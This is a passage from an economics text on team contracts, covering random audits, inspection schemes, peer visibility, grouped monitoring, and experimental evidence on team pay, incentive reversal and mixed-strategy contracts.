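Under this scheme, only the principal randomizes. Audits earn her more than the best mixed contract, which earns 183.8, if each audit costs less than about 28. She can also combine the two methods. At κ = 28, she earns 184.1 if each agent works 96% of the time and she audits each agent 5% of the time. Audits alone earn her 183.9, so having the agents randomize too adds only about 0.2.

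The AND project from the opening section needs fewer audits. When both agents work, hidden effort costs the principal only c in extra pay. Eidenbenz and Schmid show that she should audit both agents if the cost κ of auditing one is below 0.4c, one at random if it is between 0.4c and 0.6c, and neither if it is higher. With c = 4 and κ = 1, auditing both saves 2 after audit costs, and the team becomes worth motivating at a success value of 20 instead of 24. If an idle agent's subtask always failed, hidden effort would not raise pay, so audits would save nothing.

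These thresholds assume that the principal audits even when the project fails, but she can spend less by waiting for the outcome. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies contracts in which the principal sees a first outcome and then decides whether to pay for an inspection. She skips the inspection when she would pay nothing regardless of its result. In the AND project, which succeeds 9/16 of the time, auditing only after success raises the highest worthwhile κ from 0.6c to about 1.07c.

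When agents differ, the principal has to decide whom to audit. Eidenbenz and Schmid suggest in a footnote that it might be best to audit a vital agent for certain and a less important one rarely. Their own payment formula points the other way. Suppose two agents with costs of 1 produce 100 together, agent 1 alone produces 80 and agent 2 alone produces 10. The vital agent 1 expects pay of 1.11, so a certain audit saves at most 0.11. Agent 2 expects 5, and a certain audit saves 4. In general, if m_i is agent i's marginal contribution, the first small unit of audit probability saves

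c_i · f(S) · f(S without i) / m_i²

per unit, which is largest for agents whom the team could most easily do without. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study a related problem in which several agents share a fixed number of inspectors. The probabilities of inspection can't add up to more than that number, so watching one agent more closely means watching another less.

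Once the agents have worked, an audit only costs money, so the principal would like to skip it. If the agents expected no audit, the share of 1/110 would no longer motivate both of them to work. An outside auditor with a fixed schedule is one solution, although the auditor may need testing too, as in Rahman's scheme.

Audits also do not eliminate every bad equilibrium. In the AND project with c = 1, a principal who audits both agents can cut the bonus to 16/9. But an agent who expects the other to shirk then expects a bonus of only 3/16 × 16/9 = 1/3 from working, which is less than the cost of effort, so both may still shirk.

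### Inspecting one agent who has several options

*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies a single agent who can choose among many actions. The principal recommends one action, promises a payment for success, and commits to inspecting certain actions with certain probabilities. She can withhold the payment only if an inspection shows that the agent did something else.

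Without this restriction, the principal could inspect very rarely and pay a large bonus only when she inspected, as in Rahman's scheme. She would keep almost the whole surplus, but the agent would almost never get paid.

In one example, success is worth 1. The agent can stay idle and succeed with probability 0.1, make a moderate effort at a cost of 0.1 and succeed with probability 0.5, or make a full effort at a cost of 0.35 and succeed for certain. Checking for full effort costs 0.1.

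| Scheme | Payment on success | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always inspect | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Inspect one time in three | 0.375 | 0.592 |

The random scheme pays slightly more than constant inspection but saves two thirds of the inspection cost. (The paper prints a payment of 0.35 with an inspection rate of 3/7. At those numbers the agent would gain 0.02 by staying idle, so the table uses the best rate that does motivate full effort.)

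Ezra and colleagues prove that the advantage of random over fixed inspection can grow in proportion to the number of actions. They also show that a principal can find the best random scheme efficiently if inspection costs are submodular, as when software that already tracks one activity can track another at little extra cost. If the costs are XOS, finding the best scheme can take exponentially many queries.

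### Letting agents see each other's effort

A principal can sometimes reduce pay without learning anything herself. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010) shows that when agents are complements, pay falls as they see more of each other's effort. An earlier version, *Co-location and Incentives* (2006), explains this with a project that succeeds only if both of its tasks do. Suppose effort costs 1, and each task always succeeds with effort and succeeds half the time without it.

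If the agents choose at the same time, each needs a bonus of 2, for a total of 4. Now let agent 2 see what agent 1 does before choosing.

1. If agent 1 has worked, agent 2's effort raises the probability of success from 1/2 to 1. A bonus of 2 is enough to make agent 2 work.
2. If agent 1 has shirked, agent 2's effort raises it only from 1/4 to 1/2. That is worth 0.5 to agent 2, who therefore shirks as well.
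3. Agent 1 foresees this. Shirking would cut the probability of success to 1/4 instead of 1/2, so a bonus of 4/3 is enough.

The total falls to 3.33. If both bonuses are slightly higher, the only equilibrium in which each agent acts sensibly at every stage is the one where both work. In the previous section, ruling out bad equilibria for the same project required a total of at least 5.3.

The saving grows with the size of the team. With ten agents who choose one after another, the bonuses add up to 11.6, compared with 20 if they choose at the same time. Each agent needs to see only the previous agent's effort, since if one agent shirks, those after it shirk too.

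Even occasional observation of effort lowers the bonus agent 1 needs. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice with probability q, that bonus is 4/(2 + q), which is 1.6 at q = 1/2. In *Peer Transparency in Teams*, Bag and Pepito (2012) find a similar benefit in a project with two rounds of complementary effort, where letting agents see each other's effort removes the worse equilibria.

When agents' efforts are substitutes, letting one agent see another's effort doesn't lower the pay needed to motivate them. In the running example, an agent's work adds 180 if the other shirks but only 20 if the other works, so a second agent who sees the first shirk has more reason to work. The second agent would therefore never carry out a threat to shirk in response, and the threat can't deter the first from shirking. Winter proves that once such empty threats are excluded, the lowest pay that motivates the agents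 is the same whoever sees whom.

Letting one agent see another's effort also eliminates the gain from a mixed contract. If agent 2 in the running example can see what agent 1 does, agent 1 shirks and leaves agent 2 to work, so the principal ends up with one of the single-worker equilibria from the previous section. A principal who wants substitutes to randomize should keep them where they can't see each other work.

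Whether workers are complements or substitutes affects who should share a room. Suppose a firm needs at least one of two products to succeed, and each product has two stages with one worker per stage. Workers on the same product are complements, while workers at the same stage of different products are substitutes. Effort costs each worker 1 and raises their stage's chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. If the firm pairs workers by product, and one in each pair sees the other's effort, the four bonuses add up to 21.3. If it pairs them by stage, the total is 24.4, the same as when no worker sees another's effort.

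Peer visibility can replace some of the principal's own monitoring. In the two-task project, being seen by agent 2 reduces agent 1's surplus from 1 to 1/3, so the principal can save less by auditing agent 1. Agent 2, whom nobody sees, still has a surplus of 1 and is the better target for an audit. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, find that peer monitoring and the principal's monitoring replace each other when agents are complements but not when they are substitutes.

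They also conclude that the principal monitors complements more closely, but that ranking depends on the projects. In the two-agent examples from the opening section, if both agents are to work, one random audit saves 0.6 in pay in the AND project and 11.5 in the OR project.

### Dividing a limited capacity to monitor

Sometimes the principal can measure the results of groups but not of every individual. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) study a principal who divides agents with separate tasks into a limited number of groups. For each group, she learns only whether all its tasks succeeded. Each member's bonus depends on that result, so grouping makes the agents' efforts complements even when their tasks are unrelated.

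If the principal is content for work by all to be one equilibrium among several, the grouping doesn't matter. A member of a larger group needs a bigger bonus but collects it less often, and the two effects cancel out. Grouping matters when work by all has to be the only equilibrium. Pay within each group then follows the order in Winter's earlier problem, starting with the agent who must be willing to work alone. In a group of s agents, the j-th in this order expects pay of

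c · p₁/(p₁ − p₀) · (p₁/p₀)^(s − j),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that a task succeeds with and without effort. The last factor compensates agents for the risk that others shirk, and it grows exponentially with the size of the group.

The following table uses their four-agent example with p₁ = 1, p₀ = 1/2 and effort costs of 1, 1, 2 and 2.

| Groups, by effort cost | Expected pay, total |
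|---|---|
| {1, 1, 2, 2} | 36 |
| {1, 1, 2} and {2} | 20 |
| {1, 1} and {2, 2} | 18 |
| {1, 2} and {1, 2} | 16 |
| Each agent alone | 12 |

Splitting the team into two groups saves 20, and measuring everyone individually saves only another 4. Halac and colleagues prove that the principal should use as many groups as she can, make them as equal in size as possible, and spread high-cost agents across them. The compensation for risk scales with an agent's cost, so the principal pays least by giving it to the low-cost member of each pair.

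Sometimes the work limits how agents can be grouped. A firm can judge the quality of its interview pool separately from its final hires, but it can't easily group the first and last stages of hiring. If groups must consist of neighboring stages, the principal tends to put high-cost agents in smaller groups. In the example, if the low-cost agents come first, the best division is {1, 1} and {2, 2}. If the higher cost were 4 instead of 2, measuring one high-cost agent alone would be better, for a total of 28 instead of 30.

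Secret random monitoring could reduce the total to 12 with only two groups. The principal would pick one agent at random to measure individually and pay a large bonus if that agent's task succeeded. This works only if agents can't tell beforehand whom she will measure. Halac and colleagues doubt this is realistic because a firm usually has to set up its measures in advance, where staff can see them.

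The capacity to monitor may itself depend on effort. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), agents become able to judge one another by working on related tasks, so an agent who shirks is also less able to judge someone else.

### Where to put one more unit of monitoring

A designer can take the decisions in this order.

1. Calculate the profit with observable effort and subtract the profit from the contract now in use. Reject any monitoring that costs more than the difference. If the current contract already pays extra to rule out bad equilibria, use its actual profit, not that of the cheapest pure contract.
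2. Check that the new information could change what someone gets after a success. If it only explains failures, it won't reduce pay.
3. Use cheap visibility first. If agents are complements, let them work in sequence and see the person before them. If they are substitutes, don't spend money on this.
4. If the remaining problem is high pay, calculate the saving from a little more auditing of each agent with the formula above, and start with the largest. Recalculate as the audit rate rises, because the saving falls quickly.
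5. If the remaining problem is that everyone might shirk together, split the largest group whose results the principal measures jointly.
6. Choose the team again. At v = 100 in the running example, the principal does best with one agent if she can't audit. With one random audit that costs less than about 7.2, she does better with two.

Audits save money by allowing lower bonuses for the same work. If bonuses haven't fallen, the principal is paying for the same effort twice. If audits keep finding shirkers, the audit rate or the bonus is too low, perhaps because the principal has overestimated what those agents contribute. If agents know that the audits have stopped and still work for the reduced bonus, something other than the audits was motivating them.

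The principal can judge other kinds of monitoring by different evidence. If an agent works harder after seeing a colleague slack, their efforts are substitutes, so the shared office isn't reducing pay. If two agents' results don't move together when both work, there is no common shock for a comparison to remove. The value of dividing a group to measure it in smaller parts should become clear when the principal lowers the bonuses to match. If the undivided group would have kept working at those bonuses anyway, the extra measurement would have been better used elsewhere.

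## Testing the predictions on people

Firms seldom know exactly how burdensome a worker's effort is or how much it contributes, so most tests of the theory come from laboratories, where the experimenter sets both. Each participant picks a number that stands for effort, and the experimenter deducts the cost of that effort from their earnings.

Nalbantian and Schotter's *Productivity Under Group Incentives* (1997) reports the broadest comparison of pay schemes, with 408 students at New York University. Most worked in fixed, anonymous groups of six. Each student chose an effort e between 0 and 100 at a cost of e²/100. The group's output was the sum of its members' efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and the computer credited the group with 1.5 for each unit. Students saw the group's output but not each other's choices. Each group played 25 rounds under one pay scheme and 25 under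 another. Students earned about $14 to $15 on average for 80 minutes.

### Sharing, targets and competition

The surplus is largest if everyone chooses an effort of 75. But when the group shares revenue equally, each student receives only a sixth of what their effort adds, so they do best by choosing 12.5 whatever the others do. Average effort started at 34.9 and fell to 18.6 by round 25. Free riding therefore appeared roughly as Holmstrom's theory predicts, but only gradually.

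The remaining gap is weak evidence of generosity, because a student who chose 18.6 instead of 12.5 gave up only about a quarter of a cent per round at the exchange rate in the instructions.

After revenue sharing, groups moved to one of four other schemes:

- In competing teams, each member of the losing group of six paid 60 to a member of the winning group.
- Under a high target, the group shared its revenue if output reached 450, and otherwise each member got about 1. This is close to Holmstrom's group penalty.
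- Under a low target, which Nalbantian and Schotter call profit sharing, the group needed only 75 and got nothing if it fell short.
- Under gainsharing, the target was the group's own recent average output, and again the group got nothing if it missed.

The table gives the average effort that their regression implies for the first five rounds of the new scheme. It compares groups whose effort had fallen to between 10 and 20 by the end of revenue sharing with groups that had kept it between 30 and 40.

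| New scheme | Predicted effort | After a history of 10–20 | After a history of 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing teams | 75 | 40 | 54 |
| High target | 75 | 35 | 49 |
| Gainsharing | No prediction | 25 | 39 |
| Low target | 19 | 21 | 35 |

A better history is associated with about 14 more units of effort under every scheme. This alone could mean that some groups contained more cooperative people, but Nalbantian and Schotter also ran three of the schemes in the opposite order. Groups that began with competition or a target worked harder in almost every round than groups that faced the same scheme after revenue sharing. Under revenue sharing, however, groups that had done well under another scheme began at much the same level as groups that had done badly.

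Predicted effort is the same under competition and the high target, and at first the results were too close to tell apart. By the last five rounds, effort was about 25 units lower under the high target than under competition, for groups with the same history and start. Typically, a group missed the target several times and then gave up.

The predicted payoffs make this unsurprising. Even if all six students chose 75, bad luck would make the group miss its target half the time, so each could expect to net only 3.5 per round. Under plain revenue sharing, students who all shirked could expect about 17. Bad luck doesn't fully explain the result, because competition still did better when Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target to 240 or removed the random element. A member who works toward a target also bears the cost of that effort with no reward if colleagues slack.

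None of the group schemes came close to full efficiency. In the last five rounds, average output was below 300 in all of them, compared with an efficient output of 450.

Individual monitoring could produce the efficient effort, but only if checks were frequent. Students received a wage of 112.5, or 18.75 if a check found that they had chosen an effort below 75. At these wages, working pays only if the chance of a check is above 60%. When the chance was 70%, the median student chose the efficient effort. When it was 30%, median effort was close to zero among students who had already experienced the 70% chance, and sometimes higher among those who hadn't. Only 30 students took part in this comparison, but the difference was very large.

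### Team pay in real firms

Field experiments involve real work and real wages, but the researcher does not know the cost of effort or each worker's marginal contribution. They can therefore test whether team pay raises output, but not whether a particular share was the right one.

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) randomly chose sales teams to receive a bonus in a retail chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. Sales rose by 3%, and each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. Once the chain extended the bonus to every shop, the shops that had not had it caught up. The analysis suggested that complementary efforts were important and that peer pressure played a limited role in overcoming free riding.

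Shops with more than ten or twelve employees gained more than smaller ones, which would not be expected if free riding depended only on headcount. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Promoting Team Spirit with Bonus Payments* attributes this to location. The larger shops are in busier areas, where staff can serve more customers by cooperating at peak times, while staff in a quiet country shop can do little to increase sales. This fits the theory, in which an agent's incentive depends on how much their work changes the result.

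Competition between teams can also work outside the laboratory. *Team Incentives*, a field experiment in a firm, found that a tournament with prize money raised average productivity by 24%, while ranking the teams without prizes lowered it by 14%. The tournament raised productivity only among the most productive teams, and the rankings lowered it only among the least productive. Both schemes also led workers to choose teammates of similar ability over friends. Models with fixed teams cannot capture this change in who works together, nor can laboratory experiments in which a computer assigns groups at random.

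A bonus may also change how a team organizes itself. In field experiments with more than 5,000 participants, *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* found that bonuses improved performance and made teams want more leadership. Directly increasing the demand for leadership produced gains of a similar size. A rise in output after a bonus therefore doesn't prove that anyone became willing to work harder.

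### Unequal pay for equal workers

Winter's unequal bonuses for identical agents have an obvious practical weakness, which is that the agents who get less may resent it and slack.

Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested equal and unequal rewards under different production functions. They found that equal treatment was neither necessary nor sufficient for high performance. Unequal rewards can raise a team's productivity by making coordination easier, but the effect depends strongly on how the workers' efforts combine.

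This supports Winter's argument that one well-paid worker gives the others someone to count on. It also shows that resentment doesn't always cancel the benefit. But participants in a laboratory don't have to work beside a better-paid colleague for years, so the result is better evidence about coordination than about resentment.

### When higher pay reduces effort

A raise for everyone can lead to less work, even if the agents care only about money. Winter (2009), in *Incentive Reversal*, gave the exact condition on the production function under which this can happen and showed that some degree of complementarity is enough. Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014), in *Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?*, tested the idea in the laboratory.

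In one of their games, two agents produce 50 units if neither works, 70 if one does and 100 if both do. Effort costs each of them 1,000. Agent 2 sees what agent 1 has done before choosing. At the lower pay, agent 1 receives 28 per unit and agent 2 receives 43. At the higher pay, they receive 31 and 60. Their payoffs, with agent 1's given first, are:

| Who works | Lower pay | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
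| Both | 1,800 and 3,300 | 2,100 and 5,000 |
| Only agent 1 | 960 and 3,010 | 1,170 and 4,200 |
| Only agent 2 | 1,960 and 2,010 | 2,170 and 3,200 |
| Neither | 1,400 and 2,150 | 1,550 and 3,000 |

At the lower pay, agent 2 works if agent 1 has worked (a payoff of 3,300 against 3,010) and shirks if agent 1 has shirked (2,150 against 2,010). Agent 1 therefore works, which gives a payoff of 1,800 instead of 1,400. At the higher pay, agent 2 works in either case, so agent 1 shirks and gets 2,170 instead of 2,100. Output falls from 100 to 70, although the principal pays 91 per unit instead of 71.

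The raise removed the threat that had kept agent 1 working, the same threat that makes agents cheaper to motivate when they work in sequence. If agent 2 can't see agent 1's choice, this threat doesn't exist, and the raise should increase the number of agents who work from zero to one.

Klor and colleagues' two experiments supported the prediction. Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd (2019), who repeated the work in Iran, report in *An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games* that the reversal occurred in the original experiments when agents moved in sequence, including in team output, but not when they moved at the same time.

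The repeat gave a less clear result. It used the same parameters with 182 students, who played in pairs with changing partners and no feedback between rounds. In the sequential games, first movers worked 54% of the time at the lower pay and less than half the time at the higher pay. But second movers worked more at the higher pay, so average output barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.6. The principal's wage bill rose by 28%, so the higher pay still left the principal worse off, but without the fall in output that the theory predicts.

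First movers also worked less at the higher pay when their partner couldn't see their effort. Winter's mechanism can't explain this, since a selfish first agent should then shirk at both levels of pay. So something else probably also contributed to the drop in the sequential games.

The threat was weaker than the theory predicts. At the lower pay, second movers worked 63% of the time after seeing their partner work and 45% after seeing them shirk, rather than 100% and 0%. With the observed frequencies, agent 1 in the table would earn about 1,490 on average by working and 1,650 by shirking, so it is a little surprising that as many as half of the first movers worked.

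Jalali and colleagues also ran a game for teams of three, with 210 students. The team started with 30 shekels (about $8), each member who worked doubled the total, and the three split the result equally. Working cost the three members 60, 55 and 25 shekels respectively in one version and 55, 50 and 5 in the other. In theory, all three work at the higher costs. At the lower costs, the third member works whatever the others do, so the other two shirk and output falls from 240 shekels to 60.

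First movers did work more often when effort was expensive, 33% of the time compared with 21%. Even if the students were split evenly between the versions, a gap that size would be only borderline statistically significant. Expected output was about 82 in both versions, far from either 240 or 60.

One likely reason for such results is that second movers dislike free riders. In a two-person experiment on contributions to a shared good, Gächter and colleagues (2009) found that second movers were willing to punish first movers who free rode, but not to reward those who contributed. First movers didn't get the advantage that theory predicts. In Jalali and colleagues' games at the higher pay, about a fifth of second movers who saw a partner shirk also shirked, at a cost to themselves. If first movers expect this, a raise doesn't fully remove the threat that their partner will shirk if they do.

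Some of the incentives were also weak. In the table, agent 1 gains only 70 points, worth less than one shekel, by shirking at the higher pay. Managers have reason to take the possibility of incentive reversal seriously when work is sequential and efforts are complements, but there is little evidence that a general raise would reduce a real team's output.

### Whether people would follow a mixed contract

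No experiment up to 2026 appears to have tested a mixed team contract directly. The evidence from similar games is indirect and mostly discouraging.

The most similar game is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. In it, everyone in a group benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice. The mixed contract for the running example is almost the same game, since one worker's effort is enough to secure most of the reward.

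In the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, people in larger groups volunteer so much less often that the group is more likely to have no volunteer. If volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers is 4% in a group of two and 14% in a group of six. In experiments that Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017, individuals did volunteer less in larger groups, but not at the equilibrium rates, and groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased.

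People also respond to their own pay when, in theory, they shouldn't. In a mixed equilibrium, an agent's share determines how often the *other* agent works. If the principal in the running example raised agent 1's share from 1/36 to 1/30, agent 2 would have to work 94% of the time instead of 90%, and agent 1's rate would stay the same. In 2001, Goeree and Holt tested this kind of prediction in a simple two-player game by quadrupling one player's payoff from one outcome. In equilibrium, that player would still choose each action half the time, but 96% of participants in that role chose the action with the larger prize. Agents under a mixed contract might likewise work more when their own share rises, and their colleagues would then have less reason to work.

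In *Bankers, beware*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues studied an inspection game, where a worker chooses high or low effort and an employer decides whether to check. Such games usually have only a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the wage is 20, a check costs the employer 8, and a worker caught shirking loses the wage. In equilibrium, the worker shirks 40% of the time, which leaves the employer indifferent about checking. If the employer must also pay a bonus of 4 to a worker who is checked and found working, checking becomes more expensive and equilibrium shirking rises from 40% to 50%. A fine of 4, paid to the employer by a worker caught shirking, lowers it from 40% to 33%.

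In the experiment, bonuses didn't make workers work harder, and joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. This matches the mixed equilibrium's prediction about which tool is better, but it doesn't show that people mixed at the predicted rates. A game between a worker and an inspector also has no pure equilibrium that the players could move to instead.

Members of a team meet repeatedly, so they can replace randomizing with a routine. Diekmann and Wojtek Przepiorka found in 2016 that fixed groups in a repeated volunteer's dilemma often learned to take turns when everyone had the same costs. As the section on other equilibria showed, taking turns under the mixed contract leaves the agents no worse off, but the principal does worse than under the best pure contract.

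The margin for error is small even without turn-taking. At shares of 1/36, the principal needs an average reward of 190.6 to match the best pure contract, so each agent has to work at least 85% of the time, compared with the intended 90%. Errors larger than five percentage points are common in experiments on mixed equilibria.

A direct test would be cheap. An experimenter could offer the two shares, suggest the 90% rate and match each participant with a new partner every round to prevent turn-taking. If people followed the suggestion, about 240 independent pairings would usually be enough to show that the average reward was above 190.6. The pure contract would need the same test, because participants in these experiments often shirk even when working pays more whatever the others do.
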